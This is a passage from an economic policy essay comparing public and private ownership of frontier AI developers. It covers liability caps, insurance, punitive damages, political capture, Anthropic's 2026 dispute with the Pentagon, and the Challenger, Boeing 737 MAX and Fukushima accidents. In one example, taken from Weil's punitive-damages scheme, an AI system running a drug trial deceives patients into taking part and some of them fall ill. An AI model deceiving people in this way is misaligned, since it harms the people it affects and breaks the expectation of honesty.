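Limited wealth also removes the reason to make a disaster less severe. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, writes in Noema that a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to care about further harm. A design that turned a $10 trillion disaster into a $2 trillion one would be worth nothing to the company in the example. It would be worth $40 billion to the state, which would have a 1% chance of saving $4 trillion.

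A negligence rule can make a developer with the same wealth take more care, because a developer that took proper care owes nothing even if disaster strikes. The company would then compare the $20 billion precaution with its whole expected payment, 1% of its wealth. It would take the precaution if its wealth exceeded $2 trillion, compared with $4 trillion under strict liability. But the court has to know what proper care was. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil expects plaintiffs to have great difficulty naming a reasonable step that would have prevented their injury. He adds that current American law does not count choosing not to build the system as such a step.

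### Damage greater than the saving

Dropping the precaution in the first case saves $20 billion and causes expected damage of $50 billion. Hart and colleagues exclude such cuts from the 1997 model, but their bargaining rule can still be used to calculate a payment. Suppose the government counts the full harm and no contract covers the precaution. A private developer can drop it unless the government pays to keep it. Keeping it is worth $30 billion more in total than dropping it, and the two sides split that gain equally. The government therefore pays the developer $35 billion, which covers the $20 billion saving plus the developer's $15 billion share of the gain.

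The developer thus earns $35 billion for keeping a precaution that costs it $20 billion, so it has a reason to look for dangerous cuts that it could be paid not to make. If the government owned the developer, it would refuse the cut without making any such payment.

This is a stronger argument for public ownership than any in the original model, but it depends on everyone knowing the size of the damage. If nobody can tell whether a cut does $50 billion of expected damage or $50 million, the government cannot tell a serious threat from a bluff. The government also has to be able to pay. The model assumes that neither party ever runs out of money, but in the $100 trillion case the same rule gives a payment of $350 billion.

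The model also assumes that both parties are risk neutral. Even so, limited wealth makes an owner act as if it liked some risks. Suppose one design has a 10% chance of doing $1 trillion of harm and another has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion either way, so a risk-neutral society would be indifferent and a cautious one would choose the first design. The company worth $1 trillion expects to lose $100 billion with the first design and only $10 billion with the second, so it chooses the second. The state also chooses the second, but its expected loss falls by less, from $100 billion to $60 billion.

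### When nobody survives to pay

If humans went extinct, no court would be left to award damages and no owner would be left to pay them. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that governments are also judgment-proof against extinction, meaning they could not pay damages for it either. The state's greater wealth therefore gives it no financial advantage over a private owner in covering this risk.

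The people who run the developer would also die, whoever owned it, and fear for their own lives might restrain them without any law, though probably less than one might hope. Economists call the rate at which people will pay to reduce a small risk of death the value of a statistical life. A rough figure is a hundred times a person's yearly consumption. At that rate, an executive who spends $1 million a year would pay about $500,000 to lower his risk of death by half a percentage point. If he owns 2% of the company, his share of the cost of the $20 billion precaution is $400 million.

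An official who spends $100,000 a year would pay only about $50,000 for the same reduction. But he owns no shares, so he loses nothing by taking the precaution unless the delay puts his career at risk. Even if the two are equally afraid, the executive has to give up far more to act on his fear. This favours public ownership somewhat, although a hired manager with few shares is in much the same position as the official.

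Neither of them counts anyone else's life in this calculation. If eight billion people each valued their own life at only $1 million, they would together give up $40 trillion for the same reduction in risk.

Fear also depends on what a person believes. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has little fear of it, and people who think so are probably more willing to run an AI developer. A leader who expects a rival to build the same system anyway gains no safety by holding back, whether that leader is a president or a chief executive.

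### Expected losses without a limit

The examples have used a single figure for D, but nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could get. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that this uncertainty can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs $10 trillion, and that each tenfold larger disaster is a tenth as likely. Each size then adds $100 billion to the expected loss, so the total has no limit if there is no largest size. If each tenfold larger disaster is instead a hundred times less likely, the sizes add $100 billion, $10 billion, $1 billion and so on, and the total is about $111 billion.

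A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as they get worse. Weitzman, who defines "slowly" as more slowly than exponentially, argues that limited experience produces fat tails by itself. People can safely ignore the far extremes of a bell curve if they know its spread, but if they estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, they must allow for error and treat extreme outcomes as much more likely. People also value extra consumption more when they have less. In Weitzman's model, this value rises faster than probability falls as outcomes get worse, so the expected value of an extra unit of consumption becomes infinite, a result he calls the dismal theorem.

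To get a finite answer, Weitzman has to put a limit on how bad things can get. He does so with a number, here called v, that measures the value of civilisation in the way that economists value a statistical life. With a standard degree of risk aversion, his formulas imply that society should give up a share

qv / (1 + qv)

of its consumption to avoid a probability q of extinction. If q is 0.5% and v is 1,000, the share is 83%. It falls to 33% if v is 100 and rises to 98% if v is 10,000. Nobody has a good way to choose between these values.

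Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. It holds only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. The theorem also treats near-zero consumption as infinitely bad, so society would have to spend $10 trillion on deflecting an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus prefers to treat such an outcome as extremely but not infinitely bad.

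Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He was less committed to the mathematics than to the basic idea, and he thought any limit on the losses would have to be very large. He seems right that replacing infinity with a very large number does not help much if the policy depends on which number one picks. The evidence from climate economics is mixed. *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2022) found that estimates from two of three models did not support the theorem, while those from the third did at low discount rates.

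Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a short list of comparable dangers but was more worried about climate change. He was fairly relaxed about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He was also less worried about genetically modified crops because he thought countless similar mutations had already occurred in nature. Frontier AI has no long record of that kind and no obvious natural limit on the damage it could do, so his argument applies to it at least as well as to the climate.

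It does little to rank owners, however. Under the two distributions above, a company worth $1 trillion expects to lose about $11.1 billion if the tail is fatter and $10.1 billion if it is thinner. The state expects to lose $66.7 billion or $60.6 billion. Society's expected loss is infinite with the fatter tail and $111 billion with the thinner one, yet each owner's expected loss changes by only about a tenth. The state still has more to lose than the company, but neither has a financial reason to prevent the very worst outcomes in particular.

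Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem contains no policies. If nothing can stop the very largest asteroids, the infinite damage they would do is no reason to choose one asteroid policy over another. Similarly, if the worst AI outcomes are equally likely under public and private ownership, they are no reason to prefer either. But if public ownership changed the chance of extinction by even one in a billion, an unlimited loss would make that change outweigh everything else, and nobody could say whether the chance had gone up or down. Taken literally, Weitzman's argument makes ownership either irrelevant or all-important and gives no way to find out which. If the loss is finite, as Nordhaus prefers, observable differences in cost and innovation may matter more than a tiny, unknown difference in risk.

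### Insurance

The usual remedy for a judgment-proof party is to make it buy liability insurance. A developer would then pay a premium equal to the harm it could be expected to do. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to make parties more careful when insurers can observe their care and less careful when they can't. If an insurer can't tell how well a nuclear operator trains its staff, a fully insured operator gains nothing by training them better, whereas an uninsured one would have its own assets to lose.

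The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, and the losses involved are far smaller than those a catastrophe would cause.

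Other insurers cover AI risks they can price. In 2025, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to offer cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, that can pay out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The insurer and the customer can compare the tool's later performance with the figure from that assessment. There is no such figure for catastrophic risk, and even if there were, no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

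### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout proposes that the government provide the missing insurance. Developers of models above a certain size would have to join a public programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. In the first case of the worked example, an accurate fee would be 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The $20 billion precaution would halve the fee, saving $50 billion, so the company would take it. Because the company pays before anything happens, the fee could even cover the risk of extinction, though it would then work as a tax, since nobody would be left to claim on the insurance. In the second case, the fee would be $1 trillion, which is everything the company has, so it could not afford to train the model.

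Trout proposes estimating the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, the experts also predict each other's answers, and they are paid more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Under the method's assumptions, an expert who expects most others to be honest does best by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He also wants heavy fines for collusion and acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

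This could draw out private information, but it cannot produce knowledge that no expert has. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of extinction risk was nearly eight times the superforecasters'. A fee based on the specialists' estimate would be nearly eight times as high, even if both groups were honest. The fee also improves safety only if the experts can tell which precautions deserve a discount. Trout criticises the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity on similar grounds. The government multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

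### Punitive damages for near-misses

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes using the courts instead. Since nobody can sue after human extinction, Weil wants courts to charge developers for the risk of it when a related but smaller harm occurs. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer compensates them and also pays punitive damages for the chance that such a system would have done something much worse.

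In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that one plaintiff receives:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect compensation. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total loss that courts can compensate. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of E_P over all injuries. A developer therefore saves little by preventing only injuries unrelated to catastrophe.

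Suppose the system created a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of eight billion people. N is then $8 billion. A plaintiff who suffered 5% of the compensable harm would receive $400 million if that harm was of an average kind. If the risk were one in a thousand, N would be $8 trillion. No developer could pay that, and the judgment-proof problem would return. It could also return if near-misses are rare. If a dangerous system has only a 1% chance of causing a lawsuit before it causes a catastrophe, the damages must be a hundred times N to give the developer the same incentive beforehand. That is $800 billion even at the one-in-a-million risk.

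Weil accepts much of this. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he concedes that his scheme would not work well if decision-makers expected few warning shots. He also warns that developers might suppress the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, he calls estimating unrealised risks a "formidable epistemic challenge", but says that other ways of governing AI face it too.

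Trout also objects that such damages would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout adds that estimates would vary widely from one court to the next, and that a developer might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good safety research. Current law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, he was still promoting the idea, along with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

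The scheme would also treat public and private owners differently. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which governs most injury claims against the American government, rules out punitive damages. Unless Congress changed the Act, a federal AI laboratory would not have to pay the punitive damages that a private developer would.

### Capping liability

American nuclear law instead limits what operators owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but it doesn't limit the damage an accident can do.

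A liability cap makes the judgment-proof problem worse because it replaces W in the calculation. Under a $100 billion cap, the company worth $1 trillion would gain only $500 million from halving a 1% risk, compared with $5 billion without the cap. The rest of the loss would fall on the victims and, in practice, on the state, because, as Trout observes, no government can credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster.

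Kierans and colleagues still see a use for a liability cap as a reward. A federal body could certify developers that thoroughly document their risks and safety decisions, and only certified developers would get the cap. This is easier to administer than a fee or fine based on the risk itself, because an inspector can verify the documents. But the state would be giving up part of the developer's liability in return for documentation. This trade makes people safer only if the documented practices prevent more harm than the lost liability would have. Judging that requires estimating how much the practices and the lost liability would each lower the chance of a catastrophe.

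## What if the government that owns the developer is not benevolent?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the official in charge of a state-owned developer wants what society wants. He may fail to see a danger, but he gains nothing from ignoring it. Hart and colleagues drop this assumption in a short extension of the 1997 model. In that extension, a politician who takes bribes sells too many public facilities, while one who buys votes keeps too many.

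### Bribes and patronage

In the bribery case, a politician decides whether to sell a prison, and an honest bureaucrat later negotiates the contract for running it. A private owner and the bureaucrat would each get half the surplus from that contract. Many firms could run the prison equally well, so the politician can set an artificially low price and sell to whichever firm offers the largest bribe. Competition among the firms drives the bribe up to half the surplus, which is all the winner expects to earn.

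If the prison stays public, the politician has only the warden's job to sell. The bureaucrat can still replace the warden before signing a contract with him, so the warden can't count on any share of the surplus and won't pay for the job. The politician therefore always prefers to privatise.

Suppose the basic service is worth 10 more than it costs. In the earlier prison example, with damage θ of 1 per unit of cost cutting, public ownership added 1.28 to the surplus and private ownership added nothing. Society would be better off if the government kept the prison, but the politician gets 5 from selling it and nothing from keeping it.

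A politician who needs votes may instead give public jobs to his supporters or pay them above the market rate. If he can do this more easily in a public agency than through a contractor, he will keep services in state hands even when a private firm would run them better. Hart and colleagues add that overstaffing can make quality too high, and suggest some European state airlines as examples. They also consider a lazy politician, who writes bad contracts and doesn't enforce them. Privatisation locks the government into those contracts, so laziness, like corruption, is a reason to keep services public. Hart and colleagues reach no overall conclusion, because the answer depends on whether bribery or patronage is the worse problem in a particular country.

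Frontier AI developers are already private, so the politician's decision is whether to take one over. If he took it without compensation, its owners would lose their half of the surplus, so they would pay up to that amount to stop him. He could collect the money just by threatening a takeover. A state developer might also use its spending for patronage, putting data centres in contested districts rather than where electricity is cheap, or hiring more safety testers than it needed. The extra testers would make it safer if they could find the dangers.

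### Politicians who use firms

Shleifer and Vishny, two of the three economists behind the 1997 model, had already studied such politicians in *Politicians and Firms* (1994). They reject the traditional view that public enterprises exist to correct market failures. In their examples, French politicians chose the Concorde over an airliner with a wider market, and Italian politicians told state firms to build in the South, where the ruling party was strong. They also point out that state enterprises in Eastern Europe were often the worst polluters, although pollution is a standard reason for public control.

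In their model, a politician wants a firm to do something that wins him support, such as employing L unneeded workers. He can pay for it with a subsidy from the treasury, but subsidies hurt him politically. The model separates ownership of the firm's profits from control over L.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each worker costs 1, the politician's benefit from employing L workers is 2√L, and a net subsidy of T reduces his payoff by T²/16. If the state owns the firm and the politician controls hiring, the treasury pays for every worker. He maximises 2√L − L²/16 and chooses 4 workers. If private investors own the firm, which earns a profit of 14, but the politician still controls hiring through regulation, he can make the firm spend its whole profit on workers and needs a subsidy only for the rest. He maximises 2√L − (L − 14)²/16 and chooses 16 workers.

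If the manager controls hiring, the politician has to pay him subsidies for each worker he hires. They settle on about 2.5 workers, whoever owns the profits. Shleifer and Vishny therefore warn against privatising a firm without deregulating it, since a politician who keeps control can then spend the investors' money as well as the treasury's.

Shleifer and Vishny find that ownership and control make no difference if the politician and the manager can bribe each other freely. The two then choose the number of workers that leaves them the most to divide, which is 1 in this example, and use bribes to divide the gain. But corrupt bargains are hard to enforce, because a politician who has taken a bribe can come back and ask for more. Shleifer and Vishny therefore consider limited corruption more realistic.

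For a frontier AI developer, L could be work on a surveillance system or weapon that the developer would not otherwise build. The example suggests that a government could get more of this work from a profitable private developer under tight control than from one it owned. There is also some evidence of political influence over ordinary private firms. In *The Costs of Political Influence*, Olofsgård and Desai use surveys of about 8,000 firms in 40 developing countries to argue that influential firms get privileges from the state but have to give up some control rights in return.

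### When the owner gains from the cut

A government could want several things from a frontier developer besides safety. It might want a military lead over a rival country or a successful launch before an election, and either goal would give it more reason to avoid delay. It might want prestige, which favours capabilities that everyone can see. It might also want to watch its own citizens, in which case the developer's safeguards would be an obstacle even if they added no delay or expense.

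The reworked model, in which the official cannot see safety, already showed that an official who puts a high enough value on savings will cut more deeply than a private owner. How much damage he does also depends on whether he has to answer for it. Let v be the value he puts on a dollar of savings and s the share of the damage that he expects to answer for, through lost votes, lawsuits or his own conscience. The public manager's condition becomes

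(λ/2)(vc′ − sθ) = 1.

With λ = ½ and c(e) = 4√e, this gives √e = 2v/(4 + sθ). The table uses v = 6 and θ = 7, the level of damage at which refusing every cut became better than approving every cut. It leaves out quality improvements and assumes a private owner answers for none of the damage.

| Owner | Share of damage the official answers for | Effort on cuts | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | – | 4.00 | −24.0 |
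| State | All | 1.19 | −5.2 |
| State | Half | 2.56 | −14.1 |
| State | One fifth | 4.94 | −30.6 |
| State | None | 9.00 | −60.0 |

A selfish government is still a better owner than a private one here if it is accountable for more than about 29% of the damage, and a worse one if it is accountable for less. If v is 4 or less, the state developer never cuts more deeply than the private one, however little of the damage the official is accountable for.

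An official could easily fall below 29%. For example, if a hasty design creates a danger that lasts 20 years and he leaves office after four, only 20% of the expected damage falls within his term.

Private ownership doesn't fully protect the public from an impatient government, because a government can also pay for faster delivery by contract. A court can check a delivery date much more easily than it can check whether the developer was careful. If a delivery bonus doubled the value of each saving to a private owner, his effort on cuts would rise from 4 to 16, well above anything in the table.

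### Why voters learn so little

Elections can hold officials accountable for carelessness only if voters can recognise it. Voters learn as little from a term without a catastrophe as they do from a developer's clean record. If a voter initially thinks a yearly catastrophe risk of 1% and one of 0.01% are equally likely, then after four years without a catastrophe, the voter should still give the higher figure a probability of 49%.

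Voters can see whether new models arrived early and whether they work. A careless government may do better on both, so elections could reward it for the haste that makes it dangerous. A judge reviewing the government's decisions would have no better estimate of the risk than voters do.

Secrecy makes this worse. METR could publish an assessment of Anthropic, though with much of the evidence redacted. A state developer doing military work could classify its incidents and forbid such assessments from being published. Near-misses are among the few signs that risk is rising, and the only people who knew about them would have a reason to play them down.

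One reply is that private owners escape judgment too. Customers and investors learn as little about risk from four years without an accident as voters do, and they can also see which developer is fastest. Voters don't elect chief executives, and Anthropic itself decided which evidence to redact, whereas a new government can at least open its predecessor's files.

The reply is right that elections give the public no more information about a private developer than about a state one. But a government can fine a private developer or shut it down, while only another part of the same government can restrain a state developer.

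### How governments obey their own rules

American environmental law is a test of how well that works, because it holds public and private facilities to the same standards. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, predicted that public facilities would break the rules more often and receive milder punishment. A public manager needs political support to raise money for new equipment, whereas a firm can more easily pass the cost on to its customers. A fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to protect. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close an agency, and the agency may have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

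Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. They controlled for differences between states and years, past violations, facility type and local economic conditions.

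| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | About 1 percentage point more likely (9% relative to the average) |
| High-priority air violation in a given year | About 1 percentage point more likely (20%) |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.02 more (14%) |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.18 more (29%) |
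| Financial penalty after an air violation | About 5 percentage points less likely (20%) |
| Formal action after a water violation | About 3 percentage points less likely, not statistically significant |

The differences are mostly small in absolute terms. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility under the air law, public ones still broke the rules more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities were about as likely as private ones to receive some kind of sanction for air violations in general, and only the gap in financial penalties was clear.

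In the water data, public and private utilities differed most in monitoring violations, which are failures to take samples, analyse them properly or report the results. Public utilities committed these much more often. This gap is the most relevant to AI because, if nobody can measure catastrophic risk, most enforceable safety rules for AI developers will be monitoring rules too.

A federal AI laboratory might be even harder to regulate than a water utility. Local governments ran most of the public utilities in the study, so the federal and state officials who enforced the law were usually not regulating their own employer. A federal laboratory and its regulator could both answer to the same president.

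Some evidence is favourable to public managers. In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, a study of wastewater pollution, Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial motives may lead managers of public treatment plants to respond more strongly to regulators. Such motives would raise s in the model without any fine.

But fines have less effect on the state owner in the example above. If regulators made both owners pay for 5% of the damage, the private owner would reduce his effort on cuts by 45%, from 4 to 2.2. The state developer's effort would fall by 15%, from 9 to 7.6.

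Victims have also found it hard to make the federal government pay. Nuclear weapons tests in Nevada spread fallout over towns downwind in the 1950s, and more than a thousand people sued in *Allen v. United States*. In 1984 a trial judge found the government negligent, partly because it had not warned residents properly, and awarded damages. An appeals court threw out the awards in 1987 because the Federal Tort Claims Act exempts the government from liability for "discretionary" functions, which are decisions that involve policy judgment, even if officials abuse their discretion. In 1990 Congress set up fixed payments for some victims instead.

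Private ownership would not have helped those victims much. Congress had passed a law in 1984 that turned claims against the private contractors involved in the tests into claims against the government, which gave the contractors the government's protection. A private AI developer working on a military project could ask for similar protection.

The exception does not protect officials who break a specific, mandatory rule, because they have no discretion to break it. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court therefore allowed a lawsuit over a polio vaccine that officials had allegedly licensed without the required test data. A state AI laboratory that chose a short round of tests would probably be immune, while one that skipped a test required by regulation might not be. Detailed procedures, for all their faults, could be the only safety rules a court would enforce against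 a state developer.

### The Department of War and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over residual control, described earlier, also shows what can happen when a government's aims conflict with a private owner's terms. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

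On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said its concerns were understandable, but the department had other suppliers who would never claim a veto over it. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, though it accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth made the designation.

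The two threats correspond to different changes in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Compulsion would have given the government control and left the profits with Anthropic's investors. That arrangement produced 16 workers in the example. A blacklist leaves control with the company but makes refusal expensive. If the politician could destroy the firm's whole profit of 14 whenever its manager refused, the two would agree on about 6.3 workers instead of 2.5. Anthropic did not settle, although it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

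The government's case rests on reliability as well as authority. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. This is a serious concern, since a commander needs to know that a system will work in an emergency. But the restrictions on Claude were purely contractual. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the department used the model.

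In that court, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic kept backdoor access to deployed models. It had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its argument that it could not trust the company. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, but that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

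A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result, voting 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, Defense News, 2026). According to *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (New York Post, 2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained" models might shut down during a military operation. It also rejected the claim of retaliation.

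The government benefited in this case because nobody could see inside the model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges suggested at the hearing in May that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the designation. Those two later formed the majority. The third, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice. Lin had wanted evidence that Anthropic in particular was dangerous. When nobody can produce such evidence either way, the result depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt, and the appeals court gave it to the executive. A court that took the same approach to a state-owned developer would probably accept the government's assurance that its models were safe.

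If the government had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have ordered the company to remove the restrictions and replaced any manager who objected. Because Anthropic was privately owned, it could refuse in public, and the government had to defend its reasons in court. Private ownership did not stop the government from seeking the same uses from other suppliers. It also does not guarantee good terms, since an owner with worse motives would have the same right to set them.

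The administration has not been united. Curi (2026) reported in September that a senior Pentagon official had reaffirmed the blacklisting of Anthropic despite remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lin noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model in sensitive areas.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still ongoing in mid-November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels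 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

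## How have public and private owners handled rare, hidden dangers?

The rulings on Anthropic depended on how far to trust officials when nobody can see inside an AI model. Governments and companies had run other dangerous technologies long before, and after some of the worst accidents, investigators questioned the people involved and worked out who had known what. Their findings are relevant to an assumption behind the case for state ownership, that the owner can see whatever the manager sees.

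### Warnings that stopped halfway up

NASA, a US government agency, ran the Space Shuttle, and Morton Thiokol, a private contractor, built its solid rocket boosters. On 28 January 1986, rubber O-ring seals failed in one of the boosters, and the shuttle Challenger broke up with seven people on board.

The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official inquiry, that the programme's working engineers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers had put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

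NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the risk per mission was 1 in 100, but less than one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early flights. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett describe a reconstruction that used the lessons of both accidents and put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident could not rule that out, since by the rule of three they excluded only risks above about 12%. One consultancy had put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 in 1982, and another had put it at about 1 in 35 in 1983. The second estimate was far closer to the reconstructed figure, but there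 had been too few flights by then to show which was better.

The trouble with the seals was much easier to see than the overall risk. Engineers had found after several flights that hot gas was eroding them. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in an experiment, and officials concluded that they had a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has already failed. Nobody understood the erosion well enough to know that it would go no deeper next time.

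*The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that NASA had listed the O-rings since 1982 as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of them. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, waived the constraint six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

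The night before the launch, with a forecast of about 26°F, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. NASA managers disputed their data. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private for about half an hour and reversed the advice. Mulloy later warned the head of the shuttle programme, Arnold Aldrich, by telephone that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes because of bad weather at sea. He did not mention the O-rings, because he considered that question settled at his level. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

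In the 1997 model, one official represents the state and sees what the manager sees. At NASA, some officials knew about the seals, but others had the authority to stop the launch. State ownership entitled the senior officials to the information, but they did not know what to ask for. Feynman also suspected that NASA's managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep government funding, though he allowed that they may have sincerely believed their figure. If they did exaggerate, they misled their owner much as a private company might mislead a regulator.

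NASA could also do this kind of work very well. A separate group tested the shuttle's flight software as a suspicious customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. Feynman rated this system as highest quality. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because the shuttle had flown for so long. The software and the boosters had the same owner, so ownership cannot explain why the software team caught its errors while the booster team dismissed them.

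Something similar happened at Boeing, a private company. Its 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 189 people in Indonesia and 157 in Ethiopia (Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In 2020, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*).

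Some people at Boeing raised concerns about the MCAS software, but the company dismissed those concerns or dealt with them inadequately, according to AirInsight (2020). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that Boeing withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA therefore relied partly on the company it regulated for its knowledge of the aircraft.

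The 1997 model seems to fit Boeing better than it fits NASA. Pressure to compete with a new Airbus aircraft led Boeing to cut costs and hold to its production schedule (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). The model's private owner does the same when the harm falls on others. The model's public manager is slow to cut anything, but NASA behaved more like the state owner who puts a high value on speed. It relaxed its safety criteria because engineers could not meet the original ones and keep to the launch schedule.

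### A danger that the company and the state both knew about

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), then owned by private investors, ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, where reactor cores melted after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which answered to Japan's parliament, rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. It found that TEPCO's management and the regulators had several chances to act and deliberately put off decisions (Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012)).

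Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between TEPCO and its main regulator as "regulatory capture". The conclusions quoted in beSpacific's *Report* go further and blame collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. They attribute the disaster to how these bodies were organised rather than to any individual's incompetence.

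Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the 1997 model's assumptions about information. The company and the state both knew enough to act, so they could have agreed on better protection and on who would pay for it. But the model wrongly assumes here that officials want what society wants. State ownership of the plant would have removed the shareholders' interest in saving money, but the decisions could well have passed to officials who were already postponing them.

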